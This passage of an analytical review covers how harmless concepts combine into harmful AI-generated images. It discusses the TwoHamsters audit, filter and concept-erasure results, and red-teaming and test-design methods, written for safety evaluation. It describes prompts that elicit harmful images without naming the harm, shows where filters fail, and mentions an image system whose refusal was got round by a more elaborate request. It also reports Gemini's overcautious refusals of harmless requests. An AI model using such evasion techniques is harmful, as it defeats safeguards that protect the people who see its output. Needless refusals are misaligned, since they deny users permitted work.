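Designers could try to write more emergent properties into the rules. This is difficult because the effect of a word like "peeled" depends on the noun, whereas "twice" does the same thing to every verb. Peeling turns an apple white but leaves a carrot orange. A rule that replaces the colour of the skin with the colour of the flesh would work for both, provided that the model has learned what colour the flesh is. No comparable rule would predict that pet birds talk. Some researchers consider a test fair only if the training data show each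 rule applied to every kind of part it is applied to in the test. Moisio and colleagues think this standard is too strict, but even by a looser one, a question about talking birds would be unfair to a model that had learned nothing about parrots.

Benchmark designers also have good reasons to avoid the oddest combinations. Kamath and colleagues allow "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo" but exclude "a green bagel chasing a metal flamingo" because they want to test basic abilities. Unlike the spatial arrangement, the chase requires details the prompt doesn't specify, such as whether the bagel has legs, has wheels or is rolling down a hill. Hampton's work on impossible objects suggests that people invent many new properties for this kind of combination, so the excluded prompts are probably more useful for finding unforeseen outputs.

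### A model that cannot join the parts

A defender of these benchmarks can reply that emergence depends on composition. If a model draws a toy or a hand grenade but never a grenade among toys, nobody will see the disturbing combination. Low scores therefore indicate which combinations a model is unlikely to produce. In 2025, for example, Kamath and colleagues found that models did well with objects and colours but struggled with counting, positions and verbs, and that hardly any pictures were fully correct when the prompt had close to ten elements.

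Models that score higher on compositional generalization benchmarks can produce more of the combinations people request, including those whose parts are harmless but whose combined meaning is not. Better composition should lead to fewer surprises from botched pictures but more from accurate ones, so a tester would be partly wrong to treat a high score as a sign of safety.

Low scores also offer limited reassurance. A model that joins two concepts in one picture out of twenty will still produce the combination often if enough people ask for it. A failed combination can also produce something unforeseen, as when a generator added giraffes and elephants to pictures of doctors in Africa. A benchmark could record that the doctors or the children were wrong without recording the giraffes.

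Researchers may be able to predict some of these failures. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) estimates how much a model's internal representations of different concepts interfere with each other. This measure ranked SCAN combinations by difficulty better than chance, without needing any particular command. It could help a tester find concepts that a model will fail to combine, but it does not predict what new properties a successful combination will have.

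### Scoring what nobody requested

A benchmark for emergent properties would have to check for properties that the prompt doesn't mention, and it would need a baseline for each part. One possible design is to generate many pictures of the combination and of each part alone, then count how often a property appears in each set. In an invented example, a tiger emblem appears in 30% of the pictures for "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", 1% of those for "a coach" and 2% of those for "a tiger". Subtracting the higher baseline leaves 28 percentage points that the parts do not explain. This is the emergence score from CCPT, with frequencies in place of ratings. A large difference would show that the combination produces the emblem, but not whether the emblem is a problem.

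Researchers can count a feature like the emblem only after someone has noticed it. To measure visual styles that the user did not request, *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) has a vision model answer the same four yes/no questions about every picture. This reliably covers the four features in the questions but misses any others. Open-ended descriptions would cover more, especially if several people who had not seen the prompt wrote them, but they cost more and are harder to compare. A vision model could write them cheaply, although the history of GenEval suggests that automatic judges need regular checks against human judgments.

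The harder problem is deciding which new properties are correct. People largely agree about whether requested things appear in a picture. In the original GenEval study, pairs of annotators agreed 88% of the time, and in a pilot study for GenEval 2, all three annotators gave the same scores for 91% of the pictures. For candidate emergent properties in CCPT, agreement was only 0.31 after correcting for chance. The percentages are not corrected for chance, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but probably still large.

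Better instructions would not remove all of this disagreement. Hampton's lampshade book could sensibly be flammable or fireproof, so an answer key that listed only one would penalise a model for a reasonable answer. A benchmark could accept every property that some minimum share of people suggest, or compare the spread of a model's answers with that of people's answers, as Ross and colleagues did for homemade cats. But testers most want to find sensible properties that nobody on the panel had suggested, and the first method would give no credit for these, while the second would treat them as departures from human opinion.

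People would therefore have to judge some properties after a model had produced them, and add the accepted ones to the answer key. Scores from different years would then be hard to compare, because the same answer could be marked wrong one year and right the next. Later models could also learn the prompts and accepted properties in training once these were online, so a model that gave the right answer might only be repeating it.

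## How can harmless concepts combine into a harmful image?

Pictures of a car or a wine bottle are harmless separately, but if a picture shows a driver holding the bottle, most viewers will think of drink-driving. The picture would still get full marks on a compositional generalization benchmark, because both objects are there and look right. Zhang and colleagues measured how often image generators draw harmful combinations of this kind. They called their audit TwoHamsters because hamsters are solitary, and two in one cage may fight to the death.

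### Harm as an emergent property

The audit starts from a function $F$ that equals 1 for something safe and 0 for something unsafe, judged by the rules of AI platforms and by human opinion. For two concepts $v_1$ and $v_2$ and an image generator $G$, a combination is harmful in the relevant sense if:

$$F(v_1)=1,\qquad F(v_2)=1,\qquad F\big(G(v_1\oplus v_2)\big)=0$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for whatever the generator does to join the two concepts. In Hampton's scheme, "harmful" is an emergent property here because it is false of the car and of the wine bottle but true of the two together. A request that names a weapon or a sexual act does not meet the condition, because the picture inherits the harm from one of its parts.

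The viewer has to infer drink-driving from the picture, whereas the white flesh of a peeled apple is plainly visible. This makes the harm an example of the third of the three routes to a surprising picture. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of the harm inside FLUX.1, an openly available model, using attention maps, which show the parts of a picture that each word influences. They found regions for the two concepts but none for the harm. This is weak evidence, because no word in the prompt named the harm. A second test used CLIP, a separate network that represents pictures and text in the same way, so that a program can compare them. In CLIP's representation, the harmful pictures mostly lay near or between harmless pictures of the individual concepts, and were not especially close to explicit descriptions of harm.

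### Building the audit

To find candidate pairs, Zhang and colleagues had a language model role-play as people of various occupations, faiths, ethnic groups, ages and genders. Experts then chose 51 pairs, which cover hate speech and discrimination (14), violence (12), restricted goods and activities (9, including the car and the wine bottle), disasters and public crises (8), sexual content (5) and harassment (3).

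Another language model wrote about 100,000 prompts, some for a pair of concepts and some for a single concept. A program removed near-duplicates. FLUX.1 then drew a picture for each remaining prompt, and the program dropped prompts whose pictures did not match the intended concepts. Three experts checked the pictures for the roughly 20,000 remaining prompts. The final collection contains 5,851 prompts for harmful pairs and 11,702 for single concepts, plus smaller sets for harmless combinations and for image editing.

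### Why do weaker models look safer?

A picture counts against a model only if it contains both concepts and is unsafe. The defence rate is the share of harmful-pair prompts for which this does not happen. If $a$ is the share of pictures that contain both concepts, and $u$ is the share of those pictures that are unsafe, then:

$$\text{defence rate}=1-a\times u$$

For Stable Diffusion v1.4, $a$ is 48.59% and $u$ is 85.33%. Their product is 41.46%, so the defence rate is 58.54%. For FLUX.1, the product is 99.35% × 99.07%, or 98.43%, so the defence rate is only 1.57%. The table gives these measures for some of the other models. GPT-image-2, a commercial system from OpenAI, was tested on a smaller set of 510 prompts.

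| Model | Both concepts present | Unsafe, when both are present | Defence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 48.6% | 85.3% | 58.5% |
| SDXL | 76.8% | 93.2% | 28.5% |
| Stable Diffusion v3.5 | 93.4% | 96.9% | 9.5% |
| CogView4 | 94.4% | 97.6% | 7.8% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-image-2 | 87.8% | 95.8% | 16.0% |

Stable Diffusion v1.4 therefore scores well mostly because it often fails to draw both concepts. If it had drawn both as often as FLUX.1 did, and its pictures had stayed unsafe at the same rate, its defence rate would have been about 15%, so this failure accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between the two models. The rest of the gap may also come from weak drawing ability rather than safer behaviour. For example, a weak model may draw the car and the bottle but put the bottle on the roof, where it suggests nothing in particular.

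FLUX.1's defence rate is less informative than it looks, because the experts kept a harmful-pair prompt only if FLUX.1's picture of it looked unsafe. The model would therefore be expected to fail on nearly all of these prompts. Stable Diffusion v3.5 and CogView4 were not used to choose the prompts, and their defence rates are still below 10%, so the general pattern does not depend on FLUX.1.

Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-image-2 two safe pictures to merge, or one safe picture and a request to add the other concept. The defence rate rose to 33% for merging and 70% for adding. The 70% again mostly reflects failure to combine the concepts, since only 41% of the edited pictures contained both. But the unsafe share also fell, from 96% with text to 77% for merging and 73% for adding. Perhaps a request to merge two pictures specifies less about how the objects should relate than a written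 scene does.

### How far can the scores be trusted?

Zhang and colleagues told the language model that wrote the prompts to bring out the risk through the way the two concepts interact, rather than just list them. Such a prompt would put the wine bottle in the driver's hand rather than in a picnic basket on the back seat. The audit therefore measures how well systems resist someone who wants a harmful picture but avoids saying so. The attacker Zhang and colleagues have in mind wants to spread hateful images and be able to deny it, so the picture is unforeseen only by the company running the system. The audit doesn't measure how often an innocent request for a car and a wine bottle leads to a picture of drink-driving.

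NSFW-T, a filter that reads only the prompt, flagged 83% of the harmful cases, which suggests that the wording revealed some of the harm. If the prompts had been as innocent as the formal condition implies, a text filter should have flagged few of them. However, the published accuracy and precision imply that NSFW-T also flagged about 35% of the safe cases, so it flags prompts rather easily. The last column of the table comes from the same calculation.

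| Filter | What it checks | Harmful cases flagged | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83% | 35% |
| Q16 | Picture | 53% | 1% |
| LLaVA-Guard | Picture | 47% | 1% |
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | Picture | 0% | 0% |
| NSFW-T and Q16 together | Both | 92% | 35% |

The two filters together flag 92% of the harmful cases, but they also reject a third of harmless requests. Q16 produces far fewer false positives but misses nearly half of the harmful pictures. Stable Diffusion's own filter caught none of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that filters of this type detect visible signs such as nudity and gore, which these pictures seldom contain.

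The automated scoring is another weak point. Zhang and colleagues had tens of thousands of pictures to score, so they trained a program to decide whether each concept was present and whether the picture was unsafe. They trained it on their own collection, where unsafe pictures show a harmful pair of concepts and most safe ones show a single concept. The program may therefore have learned to label any picture of a car and a wine bottle unsafe, whatever the driver is doing. That would push the unsafe share towards 100% for every model that can draw both objects, and the table of models shows roughly this pattern. The program's scores correlated well with human ratings (.83) on 500 pictures from the collection, but this check would not reveal the problem if those pictures had the same mix of pairs and single concepts.

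### Pairs that a filter has not seen

If filters fail because their training data lacked this kind of harm, training them on examples should help. Zhang and colleagues trained two image filters on half of their data and tested them on the other half. They first split the examples at random, so the same 51 pairs appeared in both training and testing. They then split the data by pair, so every pair in the test was new.

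| Share of harmful pictures flagged | MultiHeaded | PerspectiveVision |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.46% | 24.74% |
| After training, familiar pairs | 90.56% | 84.87% |
| After training, unseen pairs | 68.26% | 69.89% |

Both filters still flagged far more of the unseen pairs than they had before training, so some of what they learned carried over, but they may not have learned much about combinations. Wine bottles appear in four of the 51 pairs, and flames in another four. A filter that had learned to flag wine bottles would catch some "unseen" pairs regardless of what else was in the picture. MultiHeaded also became less selective. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful pictures it flagged with the share of its flags that were right, was 57.65 for unseen pairs. That implies about half of the pictures it flagged were harmless.

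The judge has a similar weakness. Its correlation with human ratings dropped from .83 to .49 on 500 pictures from another collection, with combinations that were new to it. The lower correlation leaves about three quarters of the variation in human ratings unexplained, so the judge would be a poor guide to the new combinations that matter most here. The correlation is still well above zero, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as a sign that the judge generalises.

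*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) found much the same for harmless pictures paired with harmless captions. Models that process both text and images usually interpreted the picture and the caption correctly on their own, but failed to work out how the two together caused harm. Changing the detail that made a pair harmful had little effect on whether the models classified it as harmful. Training on labelled examples again helped with familiar kinds of harm but carried over poorly to others. The paper proposes rewarding models for identifying the evidence in the picture and in the caption and connecting the two, instead of rewarding only the final classification.

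*Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) suggests that there may be no single general notion of "unsafe" for a filter to learn. Some safety methods assume that harmful requests share one direction, or a small set of directions, in the numbers that an image generator uses to represent text. Park and colleagues tested 30 unsafe terms in each of seven categories, such as violence and self-harm. The 30 terms in a single category spread over about 22 directions, and all 210 terms spread over about 187. Directions learned from six categories covered the seventh poorly.

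Removing more directions covers more of the harm, but it also distorts similar harmless concepts. A simple classifier that caught 94.5% of unsafe terms wrongly flagged 27% of harmless terms for things like combat sports and medical emergencies, compared with 3.4% of other harmless terms. Park and colleagues studied only single terms. Pairs should be harder still, because terms like "car" and "wine bottle" are harmless on their own.

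### Erasing a combination

Instead of filtering pictures, developers can use concept erasure, which alters an image model so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. This is a poor fit for concepts that are harmful only in combination, because erasing "wine bottle" to prevent the picture of drink-driving would also prevent harmless pictures of a wine bottle on a dinner table.

Erasing a single concept may not even remove it, since a model can rebuild the concept from its parts. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, note that a model that has unlearned "Superman" may still draw him when asked for a man in blue tights and a red cape. They therefore tried to erase combinations while keeping the parts. Their method, COGFD, first has one language model list different combinations that express the same theme, since a can of beer would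 suggest drink-driving as well as a wine bottle does. A second language model checks the list. COGFD then retrains the image model to make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$L=\alpha\,e^{-D(m)}+(1-\alpha)\,e^{D(c_1)+\dots+D(c_k)}$$

Here $m$ is the combination, $c_1$ to $c_k$ are its parts, and $D$ measures how far the altered model departs from the original in the early steps of generation. The first term shrinks as the model changes what it draws for the combination, and the second grows if it changes what it draws for the parts. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms.

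Nie and colleagues report that COGFD outperformed earlier methods, but it did less well in the TwoHamsters audit. Zhang and colleagues applied nine methods to SDXL, using the ten pairs with the most prompts. The table shows how often each version drew all the requested concepts. KSCU had the highest defence rate of the nine. ESD is an older method for erasing single concepts.

| Version of SDXL | Targeted harmful pairs | Other harmful pairs | Harmless combinations | Defence rate |
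|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81.3% | 88.5% | 89.8% | 22.8% |
| COGFD | 69.6% | 74.5% | 89.6% | 37.6% |
| ESD | 66.9% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 39.9% |
| KSCU | 61.0% | 71.4% | 88.2% | 44.6% |

After KSCU altered the model, more than half of the prompts still produced a harmful image. Eight of the nine erasure methods also reduced the model's ability to draw the other harmful pairs more than its ability to draw the targeted ones.

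Zhang and colleagues see this as serious damage to the model's usefulness, but their own figures give some reason to doubt that. The "other" pairs come from the same collection of harmful prompts, and few people would mind if the model handled them worse. Most of the methods lowered the model's score on harmless combinations by less than two percentage points. It is unclear why the methods affected the other harmful pairs more than the harmless combinations. The harmful prompts may be more complicated and therefore easier to disrupt. The comparison is also a little unfair to the methods, because developers designed most of them for an older model, and Zhang and colleagues kept the default settings.

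Other studies found clearer damage from erasing concepts. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing "cup" reduced accuracy for cups to below 10%, as intended, but also reduced accuracy for wine glasses from over 90% to under 50%. The damage was greatest for concepts that resembled the erased one.

Erasing a concept can also create odd combinations. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that subtracts the unwanted concept from the numbers representing the prompt. When the method removes the car from a scene with a blue car and a dog, the colour can move to the dog. The method can also miss a concept that the prompt names indirectly, so a model told to avoid mammals may still draw a poodle. Dai and colleagues reduced these misses from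 about 30% to 10% by looking up how words relate in a dictionary-like database, and they roughly halved the leaking of colours and other properties. Such a database can identify a poodle as a mammal, but it doesn't cover meanings that arise from a combination, such as a wine bottle in a car.

### Known associations or new ones?

Nearly all of the 51 pairs refer to stereotypes, religious taboos, crimes or disasters that people knew about long before any model generated images of them. Some pairs combine a danger with something it endangers, so it is debatable whether both concepts are harmless on their own. Hardly any pairs would require the kind of reasoning that leads people to infer that a pet skunk has been to the vet. The harm comes from knowledge of familiar instances, as does the idea that pet birds talk.

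Tests that pair harmless inputs almost unavoidably cover only harms that someone has already recognised, because an expert must see what is wrong with a pair before approving it. The instructions for *UniSAFE* (2026), another safety benchmark, start from a harmful picture and split it across two safe ones, which a neutral request then recombines.

The audit does not really test prediction 1, that surprising outputs will concentrate in concepts that seldom overlap. Almost none of its paired objects overlap (nothing is both a car and a wine bottle, for example), so overlap hardly varies. How often two things appear together would vary more, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure it. One model, Janus-Pro, drew both concepts for 74% of the harmful prompts but only 18% of the harmless combinations, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the harmless combinations were rare in its training data.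 If so, the harmful pairs were more common in that data, contrary to what prediction 1 would suggest. But this is weak evidence, because the other nine models drew the harmless combinations more reliably.

The audit better fits prediction 2, that outputs will copy familiar instances, although here much of the familiar content comes from the viewer's memory. A model only has to draw a car and a bottle for the viewer to recall road-safety campaigns. Familiar images in the training data may also help models produce harmful combinations. One of the pairs with the lowest defence rates refers to a real, extensively photographed disaster, while a similar pair that refers to no single famous event has one of the highest rates. This is only one comparison, and a defence rate does not distinguish a model that avoids the harmful image from one that fails to draw it.

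Because these harms are familiar, testers can compile many harmful pairs from news reports, old propaganda and internet jokes without any theory of how concepts combine. But the list will go out of date, since a new meme can make an innocent combination offensive after a company has trained and tested its model.

### Cases that nobody planned

The audit's prompts sought harmful images, but in the best-known real incident, the concept that caused the problem did not come from the user. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people, three weeks after introducing the feature. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that users had received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that the app apparently refused to draw white people.

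Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range would be wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

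A policy of showing a variety of people and a request for a Viking are both reasonable. Applying the policy to the request caused the offence, so a list of risky pairs drawn from users' prompts would not have included this combination. A tester therefore has to consider what the company adds as well as what the user types. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised better evaluations and red-teaming in a note to staff, according to Michigan Public.

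In a more recent and mostly comic case, the food delivery company Just Eat tested AI-generated pictures in October 2026 for menu items that had no photograph. A jacket potato became a jacket with potatoes, and tiger prawns became a bowl of soup with tiger cubs in it (Mara, *Bacon Floating in Soda?!*, 2026). A Belfast café's bacon-and-egg soda bread became a glass of cola containing bacon and an egg, apparently because the system took "soda" to mean a drink (EconoTimes, *Just Eat Says It Will Pause New AI Menu Images*, 2026). Just Eat apologised and paused the tool (Restaurant Online, *Just Eat apologises for surreal AI generated food images*, 2026).

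These pictures count against prediction 2. Photographs of jacket potatoes are easy to find, so a system that copied familiar instances should have drawn a baked potato. It seems to have combined the words afresh, as people must with "cactus fish" but not with the name of a dish they know. In "tiger prawn", "tiger" refers only to the stripes, but the system drew the whole animal. The soup also comes close to the formal condition in the audit, since soup and tiger cubs are both harmless but some customers would find the combination upsetting. Still, only the failures spread online. If the tool drew thousands of other dishes correctly, it may have copied familiar instances most of the time.

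The evidence on prediction 3, about odd combinations of social groups, comes mainly from Arsenii Alenichev, whose trouble with pictures of Black African doctors and white children was described earlier. The Ethox Centre at Oxford says his 2023 project aimed to reverse two stock images of global health, the suffering patient and the white saviour. The title of *The elephant in the room*, a later paper by Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, refers literally to the wildlife that appeared beside the doctors.

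Sadki (2026) reports that Alenichev later tried again to generate the same scene. The system refused at first, but a more complicated request eventually produced the picture. As Alenichev continued to revise it, the doctor became white and the children became Black. Sadki concludes that the machine cannot imagine the roles reversed. That conclusion is too strong, because the system did draw the reversed scene once, but the drift back to the stereotype fits prediction 2.

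It fits prediction 3 less well. When people describe a Harvard-educated carpenter, they keep both halves of the combination and invent a reason for it, often an unflattering one. The image system instead removed the unusual combination by swapping the roles. If other systems behave the same way, a tester who checks only for negative traits in pictures of unusual people would miss the main problem, which is that the pictures don't show the people requested.

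The Gemini pictures did lead some viewers to look for an explanation, but of why a company would produce such a picture rather than how a Black man came to be a Viking. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted the app to refuse to draw any particular group, which suggests that some of them suspected a motive. Participants in the studies of socialist stockbrokers and female mechanics had no such motive to explain, because they did not have to wonder who had made the combination.

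## How can testers find combinations that nobody has thought of?

Most of the harmful pairs in the TwoHamsters audit were notorious before anyone tested a model with them. A tester who wants to find less familiar ones cannot try everything, because 1,000 concepts form 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. Suppose a model generates 20 pictures of each combination, since a problem may not appear in every picture, and a person looks at each picture for five seconds. Checking the pairs would take about seven years of full-time work, and checking the triples would take more than 2,000 years. The full number of combinations is even larger, because most adults know far more than 1,000 concepts and word order can change the meaning, as with "houseboat" and "boathouse".

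### Where do red teams look?

Red teams usually start with a plan. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes the main decisions: which threats to consider, what to test, who takes part and which version of the model they can use. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), red teams usually aim to cover the whole "harm surface" of a system. They organise this work with taxonomies, which are structured lists of risks. A taxonomy helps a team share out the work and remember known dangers, but it doesn't prompt anyone to try a combination that is not on it.

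Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red-teaming generative AI. One of them monitored a system that writes comments under social media posts. Each of the four people on the team had a different list of keywords, and they discussed only the keywords on their lists. Dividing keywords this way makes some combinations easy to miss. If "car" is on one person's list and "wine bottle" is on another's, nobody is responsible for checking the two together.

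Few of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed used research on actual users. When asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave answers as different as teenagers and the customers of one shopping site. The interviewees were also rather alike, with an average age of 26 and only two women. The sample is small and from one country, but prediction 4 suggests that a team of similar people will tend to miss the same things.

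A narrow start also affects later stages of testing. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* found that practitioners' decisions about the purpose of an exercise shaped the test data, which shaped what they counted as a failure. They often chose large, available or widely accepted datasets, even when the data had little to do with how people would use the system.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions were just to make the AI behave badly, while others covered a single risk, divided into subcategories. The researchers conclude that coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery", and that an exercise cannot rule out harms that participants were never told to look for.

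It is unclear whether broader instructions would help. In simulations with an AI system as the red team, Feffer and colleagues found that 18.3% of attempts succeeded when the instructions named only a broad area of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower one and 17.3% when they named a specific harm. The most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm, but the broadest worked best for the other two areas. These figures measure how often attempts produced harmful answers, not whether broad instructions led to kinds of harm that nobody had listed, which matters more here.

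Red-teaming was once less closely tied to lists. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace it to Prussian war games, in which the red pieces represented the enemy, and to later military units that questioned their own side's assumptions. They argue that AI red-teaming has narrowed to looking for flaws in models. A team working in the older way might ask who wrote the list of risks and what they took for granted.

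A team that asks such questions still has to decide what to try. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is often unclear how to look for failures that appear only in rare situations, and recommends developing tests for such cases.

### Every pair of values in 28 tests

Software engineers have long faced a similar problem. Suppose that a program has ten settings with four possible values each. Trying every combination would take more than a million tests, but a fault may need only two particular values to occur together. There are 45 ways to choose two settings, and 16 pairs of values for each choice:

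$$4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576\qquad\text{but}\qquad\binom{10}{2}\times4^2=45\times16=720$$

Every test gives each of the ten settings a value, so it covers 45 of the 720 value pairs. A covering array is a small set of tests that together include all 720. It needs at least 16 tests, because any two settings have 16 value pairs and each test covers only one of those.

Sixteen tests are not quite enough. Each test covers 45 value pairs, so 16 tests could cover all 720 only if no value pair occurred twice. No two tests could then agree on more than one setting. Each of a setting's four values would also have to appear in exactly four tests, so 24 pairs of tests would agree on that setting. Ten settings would require 240 different pairs of tests, but 16 tests form only 120.

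Five settings fit into 16 tests, and these tests can be extended to ten settings. Settings six to ten copy the values of settings one to five, and 12 more tests cover the cases in which a setting and its copy have different values. This takes 28 tests in total instead of more than a million.

Simpler systems also need far fewer tests than they have combinations. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten on-off switches, which have 1,024 combinations but need only six tests. Engineers rarely have to design the tests by hand. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that do it for them.

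### Can a covering array cover concepts?

The method is less helpful for choosing pairs of concepts. If a tester treats "first concept" and "second concept" as two settings with 1,000 values each, each test covers only one pair, so the method saves no tests.

Alternatively, each concept could be a switch that is on if the concept is in the picture and off if it is not. For $k$ switches, Serra and colleagues give the number of tests as the smallest $N$ for which:

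$$k\le\binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2\rceil}$$

For 1,000 concepts, the answer is 14 pictures, but each would have to contain about 500 concepts. If each picture held at most ten concepts, it would cover at most 45 pairs, and the tester would need at least 11,100 pictures. That is manageable, but with ten things in one picture, it is hard to tell which two caused a problem. Also, showing a pet and a skunk in the same picture does not combine the two concepts into a pet skunk.

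*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes the closest existing use, a method called LV-CIT. It pastes objects with known labels into composite images that cover the possible combinations of labels, then checks whether an image classifier recognises every object. The right answer is always the list of objects, so the method does not have to account for what the objects mean together.

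Covering arrays look more useful once a tester has chosen a pair. For the car and the wine bottle, the ten settings could include where the bottle is, who is in the car, whether the car is moving, the time of day and the style of the picture. Another could be what the company adds to the prompt, which caused the trouble with Gemini's Vikings. With four values per setting, 28 prompts would cover every combination of values for any two settings.

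Engineers often leave out combinations that cannot occur in practice. People testing image models have less reason to do so, because users can request impossible things.

### Do a few factors cause most failures?

Covering every pair is a good strategy only if most failures involve few factors. Serra and colleagues report that most do, citing research mainly on software and other engineered systems. The evidence for AI models is less clear.

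*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tested models that classify images or text after changing the inputs in ways that should not affect the right answer, such as blurring a picture. If the changes act independently, their accuracy rates multiply, so a model that is right 90% of the time after one change, 80% after another and 70% after a third should be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time after all three. Real changes often interact, so Arif and colleagues trained a program on tests with one or two changes to predict the results for three or four. Its overall error was below 7%. This supports the idea that testers can learn a lot about larger combinations from small ones, but the error is an average over many tests, so a few predictions could have been badly wrong.

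Wan and Wang (2026) looked for those hidden cases in *M³-Test*. They asked four models 1,500 questions about pictures, changing the picture (such as by blurring it), the question (such as by adding typing errors) or both. In one case, a model gave the right colour, black, when only the picture or only the question was changed, but answered brown when both were.

They then took the questions that a model had answered correctly both in their original form and after each of 40 single changes, and tested them under 400 combined changes. For the two Qwen models, 26–29% of these questions failed under at least one combined change, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual tests failed. The average failure rate can therefore be low even when a large share of requests fail under some combination.

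Wan and Wang also compared methods of choosing 25 combined tests per question. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions that each method found.

| How the tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering arrays | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays included every pair of values for four settings: the kind and strength of the change to the picture, and the kind and strength of the change to the question. They still missed over 40% of the vulnerable questions, because failures often depended on a particular combination of all four. Choosing tests based on other models' past failures worked better. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

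Concepts are also harder to test than changes such as blur, because a blurred dog is still a dog, whereas replacing one concept with another changes what the right picture is. Multiplying the results for separate concepts also fails to predict harms that emerge only when they are combined. If pictures of cars are always safe and pictures of wine bottles are always safe, the predicted chance that a picture of both is safe is 1 × 1 = 100%. Similarly, three concepts could be harmful together even if every pair of them is harmless.

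Some known failures need more than two concepts. The generator that had trouble with Black African doctors and white children failed only when a request specified both the race and the role of both groups. The TwoHamsters audit does not show how common such failures are, because the researchers looked only for pairs. The claim that few factors cause most faults may still hold for combinations of concepts, but evidence about software does little to show whether it does.

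### Searching where failures are likely

Testers can also use each test result to choose the next test. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that does this. The system builds a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, that predicts how likely an AI model is to fail on a given question and how uncertain that prediction is. The predictions draw on earlier results for similar questions or from other AI models.

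ProEval then picks questions to test. If $\mu(x)$ is the predicted failure score for a question $x$, $\sigma(x)$ is the uncertainty, $\lambda$ is the score that counts as a failure and $\beta$ sets how cautious the search is, it picks the question with the highest value of:

$$\alpha(x)=\begin{cases}\sigma(x)^2&\text{if }\mu(x)+\beta\,\sigma(x)\ge\lambda\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

ProEval considers only questions that the AI model will probably fail, and among those it favours the ones whose results are most uncertain. A language model then uses the chosen questions to write a new, harder one. On its own, the language model tends to repeat itself, for example by writing one problem after another about counting apples, so ProEval also chooses a topic for each new question. It favours topics that have produced failures but still tries others.

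The researchers tested this on mathematics problems and on questions that require unstated reasoning. The table shows the share of generated questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got wrong and a diversity score, which is higher when the failures cover more varied subjects.

| Method | Mathematics: wrong answers | Diversity | Reasoning: wrong answers | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with chosen topics | 31.3% | 0.73 | 26.0% | 0.74 |
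| Search without chosen topics | 27.7% | 0.73 | 40.3% | 0.71 |
| Unguided generation | 7.3% | 0.69 | 30.3% | 0.64 |

The search clearly helped in mathematics, where it also found its first failure after about three questions instead of 27. The results for reasoning are less consistent. The version with chosen topics found slightly fewer failures than unguided generation, but it did better with other models. GPT-5, for example, got 17.2% of that version's reasoning questions wrong, compared with 5.1% of the unguided ones.

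ProEval gets its variety by moving a known pattern of failure to a new topic. Given the car and the wine bottle, a similar system might suggest a boat and a whisky bottle. That would be useful, but the new pair has the same problem as the old one. ProEval's diversity score measures how varied the subjects are, rather than how many different failures it finds. Its statistical model also assumes that similar inputs tend to fail together. "A wine bottle on a table" and "a wine bottle in a car" are similar prompts, but only the second is likely to suggest drink-driving.

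Some testers would need persuading to use such tools. Eleven of the 15 testers Ren and colleagues asked had high hopes for automation but avoided the available tools, which they found poorly suited to their work.

### Asking as someone else

If prediction 4 is right and one tester's list misses things that other people would see, the tester could ask a language model to play those other people. *TwoHamsters* used this approach to collect candidate pairs. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) uses a related method to red-team text models, in which a language model rewrites test prompts as a particular expert or ordinary user might. The share of prompts that produced harmful answers was up to 144% higher than with an existing automated method, and the prompts were about as varied.

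A follow-up, *PersonaTeaming* (2026), explains why testing with personas might find things that testing from a list would not. Earlier automated methods mostly varied prompts across fixed categories of risk and styles of attack. A short description of a person is less restrictive, because the language model has to work out how that person would talk and what they would want. For example, a retired nurse and a teenage gamer might ask for quite different pictures of a hospital, without anyone having to specify the differences in advance.

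The study by Hampton and colleagues gives this idea some support. Participants attributed new properties to the rugby player who knits from one of the two points of view but not the other, so changing the imagined observer can change what people notice. But the participants only imagined those observers, and a language model that plays a devout grandmother may likewise produce a stereotype of what offends devout grandmothers.

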